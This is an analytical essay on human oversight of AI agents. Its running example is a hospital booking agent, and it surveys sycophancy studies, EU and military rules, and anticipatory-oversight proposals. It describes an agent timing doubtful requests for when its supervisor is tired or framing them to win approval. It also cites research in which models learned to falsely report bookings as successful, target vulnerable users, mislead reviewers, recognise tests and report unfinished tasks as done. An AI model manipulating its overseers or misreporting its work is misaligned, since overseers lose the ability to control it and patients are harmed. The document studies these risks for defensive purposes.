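An agent that asks whether an old rule still applies is using its model of the supervisor to help her. It could use the same model to get her approval more easily. Suppose the booking agent has learned that she reads requests carefully before lunch and skims them after four. Each week it makes 20 requests that she would refuse if she read them properly. She catches 90% of these in the morning and 50% after four. The agent's model of her is equally accurate whenever it sends them, but 2 get through if it sends them all in the morning and 10 if it sends them all after four.

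The two directions of representation differ in an important way. Understanding the agent better helps a supervisor direct it. A better model of the supervisor helps the agent serve her aims, but it also makes the agent better able to shape her judgement.

| What the agent represents | A use that serves her | A use that shapes her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: she or her deputy approves cancellations | It asks the right person | It asks whichever of them refuses less often |
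| Intentions: she wants shorter waits | It looks for earlier slots | It describes every change as shortening waits |
| Knowledge: she can't see the referral letters | It tells her what is missing | It leaves out what she can't check |
| Attention: she is tired after four | It saves hard decisions for the morning | It saves doubtful requests for the evening |

### Approval without control

The tracing condition developed from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism behind a person's action be her own, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the *ownership condition*. This condition excludes behaviour produced by psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion, indoctrination or strong nudging, even when the person is responding to reasons. Two of its requirements became the two clauses of tracing. A third requires a person to base her view of her own effects and responsibility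 appropriately on her evidence, and an agent that selects her evidence can prevent this.

Suppose the agent, whose training rewarded approved requests, asks a supervisor to approve three cancellations. It puts the benefit to other patients first and mentions one patient's failing sight at the end of a long list. The supervisor approves, and the log shows that a human authorised the decision. But the agent would have arranged the request to get a "yes" however ill the patient was, so the supervisor's approval no longer depends on the reasons against cancelling and doesn't give her control over the decision.

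Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that nobody properly understands or endorses to a person acting under manipulation. The system may respond to somebody's reasons, but not to those of the person supposedly in control. They don't discuss systems that manipulate their own overseers, though the comparison fits that case even better.

Philosophers have discussed who is responsible when someone else sets up a choice. In a well-known example, a captain tells Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, or the captain will have all of them shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who created the dilemma. An agent that arranges a supervisor's choices can't answer for them as the captain can. Responsibility may trace to developers who rewarded approval without checking how the agent obtained it. It may also trace to the supervisor if she kept using the agent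 knowing that it slanted its requests, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink.

The agent can influence the supervisor without manipulating her. If it tells her that a referral letter mentions a tumour, it changes her mind by giving her a reason. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if she knew how it worked. She would still care about the tumour after learning that the agent had mentioned it to change her mind. But if she gave an approval and then learned that the agent had waited until she was tired to ask for it, she would want to reconsider.

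### Agreement fitted to the user

In *sycophancy*, a model agrees with a user's views even though the facts don't support them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an extreme example from April 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

GPT-4o could do this from the user's own message, but many systems now also store information about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this information in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information about each student. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the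 person asking was in the wrong, so advice that suggested no fault at all counted as sycophantic.

| Model | Sycophantic advice without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
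| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A memory profile is a short summary of the person that a model extracts from earlier conversations. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may explain part of the increase. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

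In a second test, two of the models explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes. Their explanations shifted toward a student's politics only when the model had inferred those politics accurately. The shift was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Because agreement is sometimes deserved, they counted it as inappropriate only when a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

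Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. If models treat supervisors similarly, they will be least likely to correct the ones who most need it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the profile experiment as a stress test with synthetic users, so its figures don't estimate how often models agree inappropriately in real use.

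Sycophancy can weaken control even when the agent has no plan to deceive. Suppose the agent's profile of the supervisor records that she is proud of how the text messages have worked. When she asks whether waiting times look fine, the agent may agree and leave out the patients who never reply. She would probably not notice the problem from the conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, while their attitudes became more extreme and certain.

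### Training on approval

Sycophancy may come partly from training on human approval, but ordinary preference data offer only limited support for this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human comparisons between models' answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

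The risk is greater when the approval comes from users the model has information about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, which closely resembles the hospital's, a chatbot tried to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

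The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a traveller will discover by the time they reach the airport.

In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use with a model acting as a therapist. Only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the change, because the model behaved badly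 only with the users it had learned to target.

The users in these experiments were programs, and the researchers concede that some of the programs' feedback was unrealistic. The results show that rewarding a model for approval can teach it to exploit differences between users, but they do not show how often deployed models do this.

An experiment with real people seemed to show that training models on human approval misleads them too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check models' answers to reading questions and computer programs under time limits. After the models were trained, people approved their work more often, but it was barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading questions and 18.3 for programs.

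This evidence is now doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiment, including one that cut short about 35% of the programming prompts. In the one setting they reran, fixing the bugs reversed the result, and training appeared to greatly improve correctness. They acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive.

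Carroll also co-led the research with simulated users, so his criticism doesn't come from a general doubt that models can learn to manipulate. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. A booking agent that learns from its own supervisor's approvals has both the reward and the information it needs to adapt its tricks to that supervisor.

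### How much does personal information help an AI persuade?

The largest experiments suggest that personal information adds little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some methods also used facts such as age and party.

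Across all methods, this information increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence changed opinions by 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Smaller studies give mixed results:

- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals based on wrong information about the recipient did worse than generic ones in both.
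- In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people got advice on a fictional matter about which they had no prior opinion. Fitting the advice to their situation made it less persuasive, as did a warm tone, but the combination made it more persuasive.
- *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that using a person's context changed their decisions, while adapting the AI's style had no detectable effect on how they saw it. People whose context the AI used also felt more influenced, with an average rating of 5.20 compared with 4.46, so they had some awareness of what was happening.

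A supervisor who kept her personal details private would therefore still be exposed to most of an agent's persuasive power. But changing someone's politics in one conversation is different from getting a busy person to approve a request. The agent doesn't have to change what she believes about cancellations if it has months of records showing when she doesn't check them, and these experiments didn't test that kind of knowledge.

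### The cost of watching overseers

An agent can't represent an overseer's attention or fatigue without some way of observing it. The case for observing the overseer is strongest in cars. The Tesla in the fatal 2016 crash monitored its driver only through the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it warned him several times to hold the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found this an ineffective way to tell whether a driver is paying attention. A system that tracked his eyes might have done better. The EU's General Safety Regulation now requires new cars to warn drivers who seem drowsy or distracted. It also forbids these systems from recording continuously, keeping more data than they need or giving the data to third parties, and it requires them to delete the data immediately after processing it. The car can therefore respond to a driver's state without building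 a lasting profile.

Offices are different, partly because an employer can use the same data to judge and discipline people. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover, for example, systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, but not from the wording of a text. The guidelines also interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't use them to justify general monitoring of stress.

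The ban would therefore stop a booking agent from using the supervisor's webcam to infer that she is irritated. It wouldn't stop the agent from inferring irritation from her emails or detecting that she is tired, although data protection law might. These distinctions protect workers' privacy, but they don't match the risk to control very well, because knowing that she is tired would help an agent choose when to send a doubtful request. The Act also allows AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, which could include keeping a record of the supervisor's competence, but classes them as high-risk.

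Monitoring could also worsen oversight by changing how people work. If the hospital scores the supervisor on how long she keeps each request open, she has a reason to leave requests on the screen without reading them. A limit of, say, 15 approvals an hour would reduce the effects of fatigue without measuring it. The limit would be too strict on her good days and too loose on her bad ones, but it would give the agent no information about her.

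### Limiting, inspecting or training

One response is to limit what an AI system may represent about people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. This loses some useful help, because an agent with no record of what its supervisor has seen can't tell her what she has missed. Withholding a profile also can't prevent every inference. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately from their ordinary questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests a less strict approach, in which the agent keeps its memories but must decide when to suppress, update or restrict them. This preserves more of the useful help but relies on the judgement of the system whose influence people are trying to limit.

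Another reply is to let people read and correct the AI's model of them. The supervisor can then remove false or intrusive entries, but this takes time. A short profile is much easier to read than months of conversations, yet such profiles caused the largest increases in sycophancy for three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise found, across three memory systems and five models, that stored memories led to more sycophancy than the plain chat history, and that extracting the memories contributed substantially to this. The hospital could keep a readable profile for inspection but withhold it from the agent when the agent reports on its own work.

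Inspection also misses whatever the neural network infers without writing it down. Asking the agent what it remembers cannot replace reading the record, because a model may confirm a memory that isn't there. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes this error in its tests for sycophancy. The supervisor may also leave a flattering mistake uncorrected, such as an entry that she rarely misses anything. A second reader would help, but would also see the record of her habits.

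The remaining option is to train the AI for honesty and let it keep its model of people, which preserves the benefits of adapting to its partner. The small changes in Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 suggest that a profile doesn't have to make a model much more sycophantic. Developers can also check what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded validating users' views or not correcting them. A small model trained with rules that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% when the rules favoured the opposite values.

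But honesty training can fail without anyone noticing. When Williams and colleagues used safety examples for up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy task hardly decreased, although the model did better on safety benchmarks. Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so good results may not predict how they behave in actual use. Relying on honesty training alone gives up a second line of defence, since an agent whose training fails still has everything it has learned about its supervisor's weaknesses.

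The hospital could also restrict how the agent *uses* its model of her. A fixed form could show each patient's urgency first, and separate software could decide when she sees it. The agent could then consider her wishes when choosing slots, but it couldn't adapt the wording or timing of a request to her weaknesses. It also couldn't explain an unusual case in the way she would find clearest.

### Is it safer to represent authority than weakness?

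Authority belongs to a role, so an agent can represent it without observing or studying the person who holds it. A hospital, for example, can supply the rota and the list of permissions, check both for mistakes, and give the agent the same kind of information about every supervisor. The agent can then know that a supervisor is allowed to approve cancellations without knowing how to make her approve a bad one.

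An agent that represents whom the clerks obey could still falsely tell them that the supervisor wants something. The clerks can guard against this by checking the log for her approval. Manipulation is harder to notice when the agent combines knowledge of who has authority with knowledge of people's habits. If the deputy refuses fewer requests than the supervisor, the agent could wait until the supervisor is on leave and then ask the deputy to approve a cancellation. Every approval would come from someone with the authority to give it, so this differs from an agent exceeding its scope.

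Information about what overseers know is harder to classify than information about their authority or weaknesses. The agent has to represent that the supervisor hasn't seen a referral letter in order to tell her about it, but the same information would let it hide the letter's contents. Deleting the information would prevent both uses. The hospital can instead require every request to list the relevant documents she hasn't seen, and have someone check a sample of requests against the patients' files. The agent has little need to know how often each person says no, so the hospital can give it the full rota and keep individual approval rates out of its records.

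## Which proposals stress which direction?

Most people who write oversight rules or design oversight methods concentrate on one direction. Lawmakers and armed forces mainly regulate what people must understand and be able to do, while AI alignment research mainly concerns what the AI represents about people. A few proposals call for both directions, and one of them relies on a written document that the person and the agent both use.

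### European law

The EU's AI Act has special oversight rules for *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring and education. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
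- (b) remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The first three items concern the human model of the AI, although (b) is also about the overseer's knowledge of herself. The last two give her the power to act on what she knows. None of the items requires the system to represent her intentions, knowledge or authority.

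Article 14 requires developers to make it possible for overseers to understand a system, but not to ensure that they do. The Act separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence. In July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to support staff in learning about it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

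The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A stand-alone system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the stand-alone uses, so an employer could keep using older hiring software without these safeguards.

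The hospital's booking agent may not count as high-risk, but it shows that a supervisor could have everything on Article 14's list from the first day without the agent having any model of why some of its bookings were wrong. The supervisor who told it to leave no gaps knew what it could read, and she could reverse any booking or switch it off. Monitoring under point (a) might have alerted her to the unequal waiting times sooner, but it wouldn't have given the agent that model.

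### What makes an overseer effective?

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, go further than the law in describing the overseer. They argue that she needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. Only the second condition is mainly about representation. A supervisor who skims requests after four o'clock may understand the agent perfectly but lack the self-control to read carefully. Understanding the agent better also won't help her meet the fourth condition if she mostly wants the department's figures to look good.

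Liu and Xu also begin with people, holding that control requires humans to understand how an AI system makes decisions and to have an effective way to correct it. A doctor who disputes a diagnosis, for example, must be able to change it, and the system must act on the change. They would let AI do routine work such as data entry by itself, require human supervision for moderately risky tasks such as content moderation, and leave final decisions about surgery or weapons to people.

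They add that the interface should match the way people think. Designers can do this using general knowledge about human attention and memory, without giving the system a model of any particular doctor. Sorting by risk is harder to apply to an agent, because the booking agent harmed patients by moving hundreds of appointments, and each move was routine on its own.

### Military rules

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

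Under the directive, the weapon must also complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. An engineer could meet much of this requirement with a clock and a map. People would set the limits beforehand based on the commander's intentions, so the weapon wouldn't have to infer those intentions itself.

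At the UN, states have argued for years about what to call the human role. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks, reports that the chair's revisions moved this phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

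The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair says in a United Nations transcript. By then the wording had changed to "control and human judgment", where "human" appears only before "judgment". In separate United Nations transcripts, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, and Turkey said the words set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control.

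Two months later, campaigners wanted states to start negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. States still have no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons, although existing humanitarian law applies to them.

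How much an operator must know also remains unsettled. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. At most, she can know what kinds of target it attacks and within what limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would rule out those that no operator could understand well enough. The ban would set a demanding standard for the operator's model of the weapon, but it wouldn't require the weapon to model the operator.

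### Why do lawmakers start with people?

Lawmakers can place duties on people and organisations. A court can ask whether a hospital trained its supervisor, and a regulator can fine the hospital if it didn't, but neither can hold an AI booking agent to account. UN negotiators reason similarly. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes a paragraph in their draft recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

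This explains why the duties fall on people, but people can also have a duty to build a machine that represents its users. The EU's rule on warnings for drowsy drivers is one example, and an inspector can test such a system by having a driver close her eyes. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether an agent understands what its supervisor intends, so a legal duty to build such an agent would be hard to enforce. Lawmakers could start with something narrower, such as requiring an agent to identify who may approve a cancellation and to reject approval from anyone else.

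### When overseers can't follow every action

Work on value alignment stresses the AI's model of humans. It aims to make an AI system pursue goals and values that people endorse, so that it acts well even when nobody is watching. In assistance approaches, such as the cooperative games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent has to learn what a person's goal is, which gives it a reason to ask. These approaches concentrate on the AI's model because people cannot check everything the AI does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring may fail if agents work at unprecedented speed and scale or act in surprising ways, and that agents will often have information their users lack.

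People still need to understand an agent that models them well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should be willing to delegate *any* decision to an agent, assuming both are ideally rational about probabilities and benefits. If they share the same values and face the same problems, she must trust the agent's beliefs enough to always defer to its expectations. If their values differ, the agent's values must be almost perfectly aligned with hers. Few supervisors could justify such trust, so they have to decide which tasks to delegate.

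Such a decision can favour a less well-aligned agent. Suppose one booking agent shares the supervisor's priorities perfectly but can handle only 20 appointments a day, each worth 1 point. A second agent has access to more calendars and handles 200, getting 180 right and 20 wrong. If each mistake loses 5 points, the second agent is worth 180 − 100 = 80 points a day, four times as much as the first. If each mistake loses 10, it is worth −20. To choose well, the supervisor needs a model of the agent that includes how often it makes mistakes and how much harm they do.

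### Proposals that ask for both

Explainable AI helps people understand a system's outputs, but Lindley and colleagues point out that it is often one-sided, because the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person. Some designers instead treat the person and the machine as dependent on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing robots and software that work jointly with people, has three requirements, each of which applies in both directions.

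- *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state. The supervisor can see which patients the agent is moving, and the agent can see that she is on leave.
- *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan. She knows which changes the agent will make without asking, and it knows when she usually deals with requests.
- *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does. She can stop the agent or change its task, and it can ask her for a decision.

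This method covers fit as well as the two models, because designers begin with the points where one party needs something from the other. But its aim is effective joint work, which isn't the same as human control. Control requires unequal directability: the agent can ask for a decision, but only the supervisor can give an order. A team could also meet all three requirements without anyone accepting responsibility for the results. An agent that can observe when its supervisor deals with requests can also learn when she is careless, so the hospital may want to limit what it sees.

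Research on *bidirectional human-AI alignment* has a wider scope. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and sorts the work into two directions. In one, developers align AI systems with human values. In the other, people learn to understand AI, judge it critically and adapt to working with it. The review is useful because it brings together research that rarely appears in one place, but progress in each direction doesn't guarantee that the results fit together. When the supervisor and the agent each adjusted appointment lengths to allow for the other's habits, the appointments were still five minutes too long.

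Lindley and colleagues describe another framework, Agent Teaming Situation Awareness, in which people and agents maintain awareness of each other as the work changes. They use it to argue that transparency is more than information flowing from the agent to a human observer. For example, a supervisor who has just heard that a clinic will close should be able to tell the agent before it books more patients there.

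### Why checking each action fails

The most detailed recent proposal also works in both directions. Baum and colleagues start from the failure of *reactive* oversight, in which a person watches what an AI does and steps in when something looks wrong. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. At 40 an hour, an eight-hour day would bring 320 decisions. A research-group leader who spent a minute on each would need more than five hours, so she might as well answer the messages herself. If she instead reviewed only the overall pattern once a week, she would discover harm after it had happened.

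More time would not fully solve the problem, because each decision can look right on its own. The secretary's refusals of student meetings are one example. In another, the secretary attaches an unpublished manuscript to a reply because the correspondent asked for it and the subject is relevant. It does this for half a dozen people, each time with a good reason, until confidential work has spread much further than the leader would have allowed. Someone who checked the replies one at a time could easily have approved them all.

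Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into five jobs: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. It also conflicts with the reason for using an agent, which is to avoid supervising each step. Baum and colleagues therefore propose *anticipatory* oversight, which shifts most of the effort to planning and teaching before the agent acts and to learning afterwards. The person still intervenes while the agent is working, but mainly in situations she specified in advance.

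### What goes into a normative agenda

The leader specifies these situations in her *normative agenda*, whose four parts might look like this for the AI secretary:

- *Purposes:* keep routine correspondence moving, and give students' requests for supervision priority over press enquiries.
- *Authorisation boundaries:* the agent may decline meetings but may not send unpublished work outside the project.
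- *Considerations:* mentoring, confidentiality and the group's reputation matter when the rules don't settle a case.
- *Escalation triggers:* ask the leader when a request is new, uncertain or high-stakes, or when refusals start to fall mostly on one group.

Some of this already follows from the leader's roles. As a supervisor, she is committed to mentoring, and as a member of an institution, she is bound by its confidentiality rules. But her roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. The agenda should specify how the agent should handle such conflicts or require it to ask.

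Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons that other reasons can outweigh, because a list of fixed rules would be too rigid. Suppose the leader lets the secretary decline unsolicited requests from journalists, and one arrives from an old collaborator who now also writes for a newspaper. The permission no longer seems to apply, though the leader never wrote an exception. Reasons would give the agent a basis for deciding when following a rule would lead to a bad result.

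Roles also help with Veluwenkamp's worry that a system's response to a reason everyone shares doesn't show who controls it. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in the agenda apply to the leader because of her particular roles. A secretary that protects time for the leader's students is responding to the leader's own duty to mentor them. They accept that this answer works only where an identifiable person has such a role.

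The agenda sets the conditions under which the agent acts. It counts as oversight only if the agent would behave differently under a different agenda, which is the tracking condition applied to a document. The agenda is also a commitment by the leader. She judges the agent's work against it, and other people can hold her to it. If her agenda gives students priority and a student complains that he can't get a meeting, she can't dismiss the problem as the software's responsibility.

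The agenda states what the leader wants, but it affects the agent's behavior only if developers have a way to put it into effect. They can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into the agent's software, or use outside controls such as an alarm that returns a case to a person. Baum and colleagues expect these methods to work together.

### Revising the agenda

Baum and colleagues describe a cycle of writing the agenda, inspecting the agent's work and revising the agenda. They call it a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more detailed and better tested. The leader can also try out a draft on simulated cases before the agent deals with real people.

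Through inspection, she can discover expectations she never wrote down, such as a stricter view of confidentiality than her institution's. She can also find cases where the agenda didn't settle which reason should take priority. Inspection gives people affected by the agent's work a chance to object, although they need a recognised right to complain and the means to do so. The agent may flag a single message during the day, and she may review its work every evening and look for patterns every few months.

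The process requires the technology to have three properties. *Articulability* means that the system can hold reasons and exceptions without reducing them to a flat list of rules. *Inspectability* means that she can compare what the agent did with the agenda. A system that produces more justifications than anyone has time to read is not inspectable, even if every justification is correct. *Modifiability* means that her changes take effect reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to show whether they worked.

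Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems meet these demands. They cite a 2026 test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, which found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported a task as finished when it wasn't, which would mislead a leader who relied on their reports. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should postpone any high-risk use that needs anticipatory oversight if the technology can't support it.

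They also connect the agenda to the AI Act. Inspecting the agent's work helps an overseer understand and monitor it, as Article 14 requires, and an agenda that preserves reasons helps her interpret its output. They link modifiability, together with outside controls, to the powers to override and stop the system. These powers depend mainly on the outside controls, because revising the agenda changes what the system does next time, too late for an overseer who needs to stop it immediately. Writing such an agenda could modify the system so much that the Act would treat the organisation that wrote it as the provider, with the provider's heavier duties, but this is legally unsettled.

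The proposal's account of responsibility is *strict moral answerability*. The leader owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she made no mistake, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She may be able to justify what happened or show that blaming her would be unfair. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, the provider must answer too, and neither party's answerability reduces the other's.

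This guarantees that somebody is answerable, but it doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because a leader could be strictly answerable for an agent she had no realistic way of understanding. Baum and colleagues would say she shouldn't have deployed it. The decision to deploy matters more for human control than who explains the harm afterwards.

### Can a written agenda replace two matching models?

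The agenda has advantages over a model that an agent builds by watching people. The leader and her colleagues can read and correct it. It describes her purposes and duties rather than her habits, so it gives the agent little help in choosing the moment when she is least likely to object. Testers can also compare both her expectations and the agent's actions against it.

But two readers can understand the same sentence differently. Suppose the hospital's agenda says that no group of patients should wait longer because of how the department contacts them. The supervisor is thinking of people who answer texts slowly. The agent compares patients with and without mobile phones, finds no difference in waiting times, and carries on. Lindley and colleagues cite older research on cooperative work, which found that people can work from a shared document while interpreting it differently, and that a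 written plan still needs interpreting as circumstances change.

An agent may also fail to notice that a sentence in its agenda applies. Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on neatly prepared moral problems but struggled to pick out what mattered when irrelevant details were included. Even with an agenda that requires it to protect urgent patients, the booking agent can overlook the one line in a long email that describes an urgent symptom.

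The agenda also doesn't contain everything the two sides need to know about each other. The agent can't learn from it that the supervisor's screen is wrongly showing a double booking this morning. The supervisor can't learn from it that the agent is unable to read referral letters, and unless she knows this, she has no reason to add a trigger for patients whose priority code is blank. The agenda can reduce how much each side has to guess, but she still needs a fairly good model of the agent to write it well, and the agent still needs some model of her situation to apply it.

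It could even make matters worse by looking like a replacement. Baum and colleagues worry about an *illusion of control*, in which documented agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions make it look as if humans are in control, whether or not they are. An organisation could go through the whole process to satisfy a regulator without changing anything. They think their requirements make the illusion easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection covers patterns over time, but they don't claim that the requirements prevent it.

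Somebody also has to check whether the control is an illusion. The hospital could remove one rule from the agenda in a copy of its booking system and see whether the bookings change. If they don't, the rule was not affecting the agent in those cases. The hospital could also give the supervisor two weeks of invented records in which older patients always get the later slots, without telling her what is wrong with them. If she approves them, her inspections are not providing the control they appear to provide on paper.

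### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What people must understand | What the AI must represent about people | How the two must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Capacities, limits, output and the risk of relying on it too much | Nothing specific | The interface must allow effective oversight |
| Directive 3000.09 | The interface, the weapon's status and how to switch functions on and off | Limits that match the commander's intentions | The weapon stops or asks if it can't stay within those limits |
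| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Enough to exercise judgement and control, with the details unsettled | Nothing in the agreed phrase | Unsettled |
| Sterz and colleagues | The relevant facts of the situation | Nothing specific | The overseer also needs power, self-control and fitting intentions |
| Liu and Xu | How the system makes decisions | General human needs, built in by designers | The interface suits the way people think, and their corrections take effect |
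| Value alignment and assistance | Their own goals, and enough about the agent to decide what to delegate | Goals, values and preferences | In assistance, the agent learns from people and asks when unsure |
| Coactive design | The agent's state and likely actions | The person's state and likely actions | Each can influence the other where their work depends on it |
| Bidirectional alignment | How AI works, and how to judge and adapt to it | Human values and intentions | Both sides adapt, which may not be enough |
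| Baum and colleagues | The agenda and the pattern of the agent's actions | The purposes, limits and reasons in the agenda | Inspection and revision bring the agenda and the agent's behaviour together |
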